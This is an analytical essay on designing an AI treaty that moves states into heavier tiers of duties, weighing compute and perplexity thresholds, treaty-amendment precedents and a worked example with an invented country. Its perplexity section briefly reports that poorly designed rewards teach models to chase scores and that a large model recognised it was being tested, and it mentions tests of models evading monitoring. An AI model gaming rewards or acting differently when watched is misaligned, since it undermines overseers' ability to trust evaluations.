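Anthropic supported the Californian law with its threshold of 10^26, which it called a starting point. Since June 2026 it has urged a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold on its own misses capable models, and says that because of it the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal more credible than one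 that would mainly affect other companies.

The proposed correction is about the right size, but it will soon be out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls tenfold in a little over 15 months. A threshold of 10^25 in December 2026 is therefore roughly equivalent to 10^26 in September 2025, when California adopted its law. By early 2028 the equivalent figure would be 10^24. Even with an annual review, the threshold would be up to six times too high just before each revision, and California's reviewers would also have to persuade the legislature every time.

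A formula could lower the threshold by a set factor each year without a vote, much as the American limit on duty-free imports rises by $5 million a year. But the sixfold rate is only an average over past models. If the true rate were threefold, a threshold that fell sixfold a year would be eight times too low after three years and would include states that had done little.

### The argument over perplexity

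AI developers began looking for a better way to measure models in late 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. If it typically gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model gives the correct piece a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

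OpenAI suggests that developers could adopt common limits on loss and not go below each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike a test score, doesn't reach a maximum. Developers can also calculate it before the later, possibly riskier stage of training. Most importantly, it reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

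Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures and accepted loss as a research tool, but objected to it as the basis for a limit. His main reason is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. 机器之心 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
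|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made a similar point about compute thresholds nearly two years earlier, when developers were turning to models that reason at length before answering. It also suggested that gains from pretraining might be stalling, but OpenAI's recent figures don't support this.

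In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated from 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that ability at constant perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued under a perplexity limit (the uncertainty range is 35 to 75%). A perplexity threshold reviewed every three years would be about 21 points out of date by the time of each review, which is about a year and a half of progress for the best open models. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for the leading private models.

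Kaplan's next objection matters more for a rule between states. A developer can make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training winds down or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity whatever else it can do. A government that wanted to stay in the lower tier could ask its developers for such adjustments, which would be cheaper than hiding income and harder to detect. Developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result to get a low score on a broad capabilities index.

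Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores, and in Anthropic's tests, the company's larger recent models misbehaved less than its smaller ones. He calls the test results preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

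A more basic difficulty in comparing countries is that different models' perplexity is hard to compare, because models divide text into pieces in different ways and learn from different data, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic and OpenAI used different texts, so their figures can't be compared directly. An international body would need its own secret set of texts and access to the version of each model that existed before the later stages of training, which developers rarely release.

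Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add a capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also wants independent evaluators inside the companies to test unreleased models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them. These measures would show a state's position much better than a count of chips or operations. But a government would have to let outsiders examine its companies' most valuable secrets before anyone had decided the state's tier.

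## How can a state be bound in advance to duties it will owe later?

When a state joins a treaty, it can agree to accept changes made later. Governments have done this in treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals, ship safety and chemical weapons, though mostly for changes to numbers, dates and technical lists rather than for new kinds of duty. These procedures usually take about a year or more, by which time a compute threshold would be several times too high. One draft AI treaty allows immediate changes, but the United States and China must both approve any that last longer than thirty days.

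### Why an ordinary amendment is not enough

Under Article 40(4) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it. If countries A and B accept a lower limit on AI training and C does not, the lower limit applies between A and B, but the old limit still applies between C and each of them.

Letting a state reject an amendment and keep the old version would defeat a graduation rule, because the state due for heavier duties has the most reason to do so. But Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so a treaty can set its own amendment procedure. By ratifying the treaty, a state consents to that procedure for every later change. The nuclear treaty's procedure makes amendment harder, but other treaties make it easier.

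### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, in the text on PacLII, the parties can "adjust" how much of a listed chemical each country may produce or consume, and by when. The Secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, as long as that majority includes a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments, and it binds every party, including those that voted against it, with no opt-out.

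Suppose 100 Article 5 parties and 40 developed countries vote. An adjustment needs 94 votes, including at least 51 from the Article 5 parties and 21 from the developed countries. Twenty developed countries could therefore block a change that the other 120 parties supported. The original rule instead required the majority to represent at least half of world consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the largest users. The 1990 London Amendment replaced that requirement, according to UNEP's text.

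The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 (UNEP, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*), apparently by consensus each time. The 1990 adjustments turned a planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. The parties adopted them on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The 1995 adjustments also took effect about eight months after adoption (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). In 2007 the parties used the procedure to bring forward developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs by about ten years, without asking each country to ratify the change.

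But the parties can't use an adjustment to add a chemical to the treaty. That requires an ordinary amendment, so HFCs needed the Kigali Amendment, which binds only the parties that have ratified it.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, used to wait for governments to accept each amendment to its safety treaty, SOLAS. Governments amended the 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973. None of those amendments received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Many governments probably had no objection but never completed the formalities.

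The 1974 version reversed the default for most of its technical rules. An amendment now takes effect after two years unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The treaty text on i-law allows a two-thirds majority in IMO's safety committee to choose a different period of at least one year. IMO reports that amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Even if an amendment takes effect, a government that objected is not bound by it.

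The tonnage test gives countries with large fleets more weight, which may have helped win their consent. An AI treaty with a similar test based on computing power would give the United States a veto, because it hosts well over half of the known total.

### Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but many of its declaration and inspection duties depend on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. One vote against an ordinary amendment is enough to defeat it. The schedules have an easier procedure, set out in *Article XV*:

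1. A party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the treaty's agency, the OPCW, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member governments, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved.
4. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides at its next session, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.
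5. The change normally binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

An objection therefore forces a debate but does not exempt the objector. If no one objects, the whole process should take no more than about 360 days.

The parties first changed the schedules in 2019, after an attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents, according to the decision published by the Government of Canada. The Council recommended the proposal 90 days later. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, objected in April 2019.

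Russia also had a rival proposal with five parts. One part lacked support because the OPCW's staff found that the chemicals in it did not meet the treaty's criteria. Russia dropped that part in September, which allowed the conference to approve both proposals by consensus in November (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The changes took effect for all parties on 7 June 2020, as the OPCW (2019) had announced. The process took almost 20 months, about eight more than it would have taken without Russia's objection.

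Delay can also change what a new duty covers. States did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks were developed. A government that expects an AI threshold to fall could similarly finish a large training run before the new limit applies.

States still have to implement a binding change domestically. According to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, by Australia's safeguards office (ASNO), the office consulted industry and had the regulations amended by the June deadline. It found no Australian producers or users of the chemicals, so the change cost industry nothing. A lower AI threshold, by contrast, would affect some of the world's most valuable companies.

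### Writing the future duty into the treaty

A treaty can also contain the heavier duty from the start. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required parties to halve their use of CFCs from mid-1998 unless the parties voted otherwise. Stopping the cut would have needed two-thirds of the votes, from countries with at least two-thirds of total consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore have kept the cut in place by themselves. The parties never tested this voting rule, because the stricter adjustments of 1990 replaced the cut.

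That duty depended on a date, but the trigger can also be a measurement, as with the limits on nuclear material in the small quantities protocol. However, a trigger takes effect automatically even if the drafters chose a bad indicator, so the treaty also needs a way to correct the indicator.

### Changing the threshold or moving one state

Suppose an AI treaty puts a state in its upper tier if a company based there trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a company then trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, moving its state to the upper tier only applies the existing rule and requires a finding of fact. Lowering the limit to 10^25 would change the rule for every state and require a judgement about technology.

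A vote that binds every party suits changes to the rules for all of them, and a trigger in the treaty suits moving a single state to heavier duties. Tacit acceptance with an opt-out is a poor way to move a single state, because that state has the strongest reason to object, as the climate convention's annexes show. It works better for ship safety, where no amendment singles out one country.

The table shows estimates of how far a compute threshold would drift during each procedure if the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year.

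| Procedure | Can one state escape the change? | Time | Threshold too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | No | About 14 months, including notice of the proposal | 8 times |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Yes, by objecting | 18–24 months after adoption | 15–36 times |
| Chemical schedule change | No | 12 months without an objection, 20 in 2018–20 | 6–19 times |
| Trigger in the treaty | No | Whatever the treaty sets | Depends on the formula |

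When there are few frontier states, though, setting the threshold can amount to deciding which state takes on heavier obligations. If the largest training runs in three countries used 4 × 10^26, 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would move only the second country into the heavier tier. Its government would treat the vote on the threshold as a vote on its own status.

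Existing treaties also limit what governments accept in advance. The simplified procedure for amending the Chemical Weapons Convention can't change the rules on challenge inspections, in which one state demands an inspection of another, or parts of the annex on confidentiality. An upper tier for AI would probably involve similarly intrusive duties. Governments would be more likely to accept these duties if the original treaty described them fully and left only the threshold to later votes.

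### Who could change the limits in the AI drafts

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The draft includes a procedure for revising these limits, but it has no graduation rule because the limits are the same for every state.

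Under Article III, a technical body proposes changes to the limits, and each member of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, so the limits would need revising less often.

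Other parties have no right to object to a new limit. They can raise concerns about how the agreement works in practice and recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. Amendments to the agreement itself take effect when the Council's members agree. A third country that joined would therefore consent in advance to whatever limits the United States and China chose together. Those two countries would accept the original limits, but neither would have to accept a stricter one for more than thirty days. The countries with the most advanced AI would so give up the least control over their future duties.

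Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads this power more widely. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. Its Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Council has 24 hours to seek consensus on a change to the limits, then decides by majority. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so six votes could change the limits for the whole world, even if the United States and China both voted against. Amending the treaty's articles is much harder because any party can block an amendment. This version is fairer to smaller countries, but it is hard to imagine either the United States or China accepting it.

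Scholefield and colleagues propose a looser arrangement in their Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and perhaps add other measures. If they found that a model above the threshold posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its developer paused work. The proposal leaves the decision to people who understand the models, but it has no voting rule or procedure for objections. The institutes belong to governments, so an American and a Chinese institute could easily reach different conclusions about the same threshold.

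The other proposals in their review differ on how often to revise. One would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year, and another paper suggests revising as often as every couple of months. If the yearly improvement were sixfold, a threshold would become about 35% too high in two months.

### Would a state leave instead?

A government may refuse to obey a rule its state accepted in advance, especially if a previous government signed the treaty. It can object that nobody consented to this particular duty, and then withdraw. One reply is that consenting in advance is itself a use of sovereignty, but this reply gets weaker as the power to change the rules gets broader. Under a published formula, a state knows roughly what it may owe, which it would not know if it joined MIRI's draft.

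A long notice period makes it harder for a state to escape new duties by withdrawing. Suppose a state has six months between crossing a threshold and owing the new duties. If the treaty requires three months' notice, as the nuclear treaty does, the state can leave before those duties begin. Twelve months' notice, which both MIRI drafts require, would bind it to them for at least six months. The longer notice also gives the other parties time to negotiate or prepare, though it can't force a government to comply in the meantime.

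Under the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the treaty allows otherwise, so a state that leaves to escape the upper tier's duties also loses the treaty's benefits. One proposal in Scholefield and colleagues' review would require certified countries to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, which would make leaving expensive for a country that depends on foreign markets or models.

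Scher and colleagues go much further, proposing that a departing state hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips during the notice period. Other countries could still use force against dangerous AI projects there after it left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the notice-period measures go beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in past treaties. They also suggest chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Such chips might make withdrawal ineffective, but before joining, a government would have to trust its rivals with the power to shut down its data centres.

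A state is also less likely to leave an agreement if it has a way to contest decisions. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), which sets catch limits on the high seas, lets a member object to a decision within 60 days of being notified. The member must give reasons and adopt alternative measures with an equivalent effect, and an independent panel then reviews the objection. SPRFMO's *Article 17* page lists three objections, by Russia in 2013 and 2023 and by Ecuador in 2018. In Ecuador's case, the panel considered whether the division of the catch was unjustifiably discriminatory, according to the abstract of *The Objection by the Republic of Ecuador to a Decision* (2023).

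Russia was still a member ten years after its first objection, and the panel that reviewed its second objection reported on 1 July 2023, the same year as the disputed decision (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel*, 2023). A similar panel could hear a state's claim that outsiders had overestimated its training compute. But the panel would need access to company secrets, and every state would have a reason to object if the new duties did not apply during the review.

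## What would an automatic graduation rule for AI have to contain?

An automatic rule for AI would need several indicators, any one of which could move a state to the upper tier. It would also need a compute threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient. It would have to act on plans for large data centres, use outside data as well as the state's own, and impose new duties within weeks or months. Even then, it would be slow to cover a small state that downloads a powerful model.

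Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule for states. The nearest suggestion comes from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026), which proposed binding duties on extreme risks only for AI systems above a threshold of compute and capability, but that threshold applies to systems rather than states. Others have proposed single parts of the rule, mostly for limits that would bind every state equally. The combination described here and its numbers are inferences from how other regimes have worked.

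### How a state can jump tiers

Downloading or stealing a powerful AI model could take a state from one tier to the next in a day. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's own choice of 35 tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

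At one byte per parameter, Kimi-K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 35 H100 chips. Outsiders would not notice so few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, note that even 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. So a country with no AI developers can be roughly half a year behind the leaders.

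If downloading a strong enough model were sufficient to graduate a state, nearly every country would graduate the day one was published, and the tiers would no longer distinguish between states. The main safeguard therefore has to apply before release, in the state where the developer is based. In other states, a downloaded model should probably count toward graduation only if the country also has enough chips to run it on a large scale.

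Companies also hold most AI capability, so a government may not know that one of its developers has crossed a threshold. A rule that relies on government reports would often take effect late.

### The parts of the rule

Every part has a precedent, and every part also has a case that warns against it.

| Part | Case in favour | Warning | Proposed for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tests, any one enough | The aviation offset scheme's two tests | The WTO tests of 2019, which about thirty members had reason to block | Not for states |
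| A threshold that moves by formula | The American duty-free limit, which rises every year | IDA's cutoff, which rose more slowly than world incomes | Regular revision, but not by formula |
| Little or no persistence test | The small quantities protocol | IDA's early graduates, many of which came back | EU AI Act, for models |
| Outside data | World Bank income classes in the EU's tariff scheme | Namibia, reclassified after the UN revised its population | Scher and colleagues |
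| Upper tier when data are missing | The ozone parties' 1994 decision | Countries that kept temporary ozone status without reporting | A related presumption in Scher and colleagues' draft |
| Light duties first | The WTO customs agreement | India's export subsidies, whose transition period had already expired | Scher and colleagues, for the treaty as a whole |
| A way back | IDA, which readmitted 13 countries | American product limits, which the same goods can cross repeatedly | EU AI Act, for some models |

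Suppose the rule moves a state up if it meets any one of these tests:

- Training: an organisation based there trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold falls threefold each year.
- Capacity: a single data centre there has, or is about to have, more than 50,000 H100-equivalents.
- Ability: an organisation there has trained a model that scores above 170 on a broad capabilities index, or has obtained one while the country has at least 10,000 H100-equivalents.

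A single test would be too easy to avoid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to gain ability without much training compute. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or fine-tune an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. The ability test is meant to catch these cases. For similar reasons, the IAEA (2014) considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities together when it plans inspections, although it relies on judgement more than an automatic trigger could.

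The starting figures are guesses. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only four set a training limit, with absolute limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The compute threshold falls threefold each year, which is the slower of the two rates of efficiency gain considered earlier. Using the slower rate makes the rule less likely to catch states that have done little. The ability threshold stays fixed because it is meant to catch dangerous models, not only the leading ones.

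Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect states to renegotiate such thresholds continually, up or down. Negotiators can respond to surprises that a formula misses, but a state near the threshold can stall the talks. It might be better to apply the formula by default and have the parties vote only on corrections.

Requiring a state to stay above the threshold for a long time before it graduates would achieve little. Waiting makes sense for national income, which can fall back, but a state that has trained or copied a model will still have it next year. Estimates of computing capacity do need checking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that its estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. From that error alone, a site that seems to have 50,000 H100-equivalents could have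 between 36,000 and 70,000. A second reading or a count by inspectors would resolve the uncertainty in weeks.

Outside observers can see much of the world's AI computing, but far from all of it. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46%, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79%, and most of its sites are in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

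Satellites reliably find computing sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use 10 megawatts. Sites a tenth that size are harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. But a government that deliberately hid a site might be able to conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

So the rule would also need reports from the state itself. Scher and colleagues' draft would require each party to keep a register of all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could then compare the register with satellite images and sales records.

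Presuming that a state belongs in the upper tier gives its government a reason to fill any gaps in the information. The same draft includes a severe version of this presumption, which treats unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. For states, the presumption should apply only when there is something to explain, such as a 10-megawatt site whose user nobody can identify. Otherwise a poor country with no AI industry could be placed in the upper tier because an overworked official missed a form.

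Light duties could begin two weeks after a state meets a test. They might include the chip register, advance notice of large training runs, and a law that lets the government demand this information from companies. Heavier duties would follow after six months, or before a new data centre opens if that is sooner. These would include resident inspectors, security standards for model weights, independent testing before release, and a power to pause training.

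Even six months is a long time in AI. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, they would gain about 7 points while the state prepared, which is close to the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

Returning a state to the lower tier is harder to design for AI than for development finance. A state can show that it has shut down a data centre and destroyed the chips, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. If it had moved up because of its computing capacity, it could return after, say, a year at least 20% below the threshold. If it had moved up because of what its models could do, it could return only if the parties raised that threshold, presumably because they had become better at controlling such models. EU law has a simpler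 route for developers. One whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons (European Commission's *Article 52*).

### Triggers based on plans

A rule triggered by the opening of a data centre would give months less warning than one triggered by the decision to build it. Under the current small quantities protocol, a state loses its inspection relief as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. Similarly, under draft UK government regulations, an operator must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to change the purpose of a nuclear facility. States already have to give the IAEA design information early, and Whitlock (2024) describes a voluntary practice of discussing inspections with designers even earlier.

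The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, even if training hasn't finished. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know this before training ends because they plan it carefully and allocate the computing power in advance.

Data centres give even longer notice. Among the sites Epoch AI has tracked, reaching a gigawatt of power took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Satellite images show when builders clear the land and when they finish the roof. Epoch AI normally assumes that installing and connecting the equipment takes another 150 days after the roof is finished, before operations start.

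Chip orders are better evidence of plans to train AI than cleared land is, because a large data centre may have nothing to do with AI training. Few companies make the parts, so the supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor, as the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website argues. A state that makes its own chips would be harder to monitor because it wouldn't need to order them from abroad.

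Plans can also fall through. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after construction had begun there. Microsoft paused the second phase of a Wisconsin site in January 2025. A sensible rule would therefore require little at the start and more as a project becomes harder to reverse. When land clearing began for a site above the capacity threshold, the state would declare the site's design and intended customers but stay in its tier. It would move up when the operator finished the roof or ordered the chips, whichever came first.

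Such a trigger would still miss some projects. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. The contracts that would show which AI company uses a site are also often secret.

It is also unclear how much warning is enough, so any transition period would be partly a guess. The open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) include how long actors with different starting capabilities would take to produce AI chips, build a data centre or reach a particular level of model ability.

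### Finke's conditions for relaxing limits

Finke studies the opposite problem of when states should loosen an agreed limit on training compute. Finke looked for precedents in arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. These agreements mainly set out how a dissatisfied party can leave. None specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely, so they are of little help to states that want to know when a restriction has served its purpose.

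Finke proposes four properties that a good condition for relaxing limits should have, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: it tracks the real danger, even when companies and governments try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: states keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

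These properties often conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but the danger may be no smaller by then. Progress in AI safety research is a more accurate guide to the danger, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough. Finke recommends starting with a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

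A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have about that long to respond. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

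The four properties are just as useful for judging a rule that tightens duties, but I would rank them differently. It makes sense to put accuracy first when states relax a shared limit, because a mistake endangers all of them. When a rule adds duties for one state, that state has a strong reason to dispute the measurement, so verifiability should rank above sovereignty and probably level with accuracy.

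The building times also apply to a graduation rule. If a data centre can open four months after construction starts, a fixed six-month transition could end after the site has already trained a model, so the rule brings the heavier duties forward to the opening date. The four-month notice period for withdrawal is unsuitable because it is too short to keep a state in the agreement until the heavier duties begin. Finke included the withdrawal clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

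### Twenty-four months in one country

Meridia is an invented country with a small AI industry and 8,000 H100-equivalents. Its largest training run so far used 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares the rule with a review held every three years, most recently in month 0.

| Month | What happens | Under the rule | Under the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Meridia is below every threshold | Lower tier | Lower tier |
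| 2 | A company clears land for a site of 60,000 H100-equivalents | Meridia declares the design and customers | No change |
| 6 | A local firm downloads a foreign model that scores 171 | No change, because Meridia has too few chips | No change |
| 9 | Builders finish the roof | Upper tier; light duties begin within two weeks | No change |
| 14 | The site opens | Heavy duties begin | No change |
| 17 | A developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Independent testing before release | No change |
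| 24 | No further events | 15 months of light duties so far, 10 of heavy | No duties before month 36 |

By month 17 the training threshold has fallen from 10^25 to about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the new model's training compute is nearly twice the threshold. The developer can train the model in about 23 days on a tenth of the site. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would not have moved Meridia to heavier obligations during the two years.

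From month 6, somebody in Meridia has a model above the ability threshold. The rule leaves a gap of three months with no duties and eight months without the heavy ones. Under the review, the gap is at least 30 months. At its recent rate, the frontier would advance by about 35 points in that time. If the review also included a second assessment and a three-year preparation period, as the UN's process does, Meridia's duties would begin in month 108, eight and a half years after the download.

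The comparison depends partly on when the review happens to fall. If a review had fallen in month 7 and its duties had begun immediately, they would have applied to Meridia two months earlier than under the rule. But if the download is equally likely at any point in a three-year cycle, the next review would be 18 months away on average.

If nobody had built the large data centre, the three-month gap could have lasted indefinitely, with Meridia keeping its downloaded model and 8,000 chips without moving up. Lowering the chip requirement to 1,000 would cover Meridia, but it would also bring in many other countries and rely on figures that satellites can't check.

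Meridia could also escape the heavy duties by withdrawing. Under Finke's notice period, it could give notice in month 9 and leave in month 13, a month before the site opened.

### The case against AI tiers

Most advanced chips and AI capabilities are in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Other countries may suspect that tiers would keep them behind. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, complains that some countries are pursuing strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". Inspections for every newcomer could be seen as another way to hold countries back.

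Unlike the nuclear treaty, this rule would put the leaders under the heaviest duties from the first day. The broader legal idea that a state's duties should depend on its capabilities, described in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025), supports this. The rule would also avoid treating developing countries as one group. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) already divides them into types by AI capability. But the complaint has some merit, because the leaders built their early models without inspectors and newcomers could not.

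ICT4Peace thinks a binding regime will not attract broad support unless it also offers access to AI, for example through shared regional computing. This seems politically right, but under the rule a shared centre with 60,000 H100-equivalents would move its host state to the upper tier. The parties could count such a centre separately if an international body ran it.

A government might also want to be in the upper tier if that brought more power, such as a seat on a council like the one that controls the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft. The rule would then reward states for racing to build data centres, so votes and access to chips should not depend on a state's tier. The leading states would probably still demand more votes, and the others might have to accept this to get them to join.

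False triggers are likely because the world is building so many data centres. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, puts the capacity under construction in September 2025 at more than 23 gigawatts, with about three-quarters of it in the United States. That leaves about 6 gigawatts elsewhere, enough for more than a hundred sites of 50 megawatts, roughly the size at which the capacity test would apply. Many of those sites will never train a frontier model. A false trigger would impose little burden if it led only to a declaration and a register, and if the duties ended when the operator cancelled the project. Scher and colleagues would also allow exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

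The objection that states may refuse to be measured is harder to answer. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and a country that imports chips can lose its supply if it won't report how it uses them. Neither is enough for a country that makes its own chips. Aarne and Petrie propose devices on chips that would enforce agreed limits, but acknowledge that nothing would stop such a country from producing chips without them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that spreading training across many places could make verification much harder. So the rule could work automatically for most countries, but for China and the United States it would depend on their continued cooperation.

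One objection is that duties should apply to developers rather than states. Companies train the models, and the EU and California already regulate them directly. A rule for developers also works before a model's release, the only time anyone can prevent a state from gaining capability suddenly by downloading it. I think the objection is largely right about duties such as testing a model or protecting its weights, which should follow the developer wherever it is based.

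But many countries have no law imposing those duties. Schwab and colleagues found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but that doing so gave none of them an obligation aimed at general-purpose models. South Africa had no relevant provisions, and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. If only some countries regulate developers, a company can move to one that doesn't. A tier for states could require the host government to pass such a law, admit inspectors and track chips before the company arrives.
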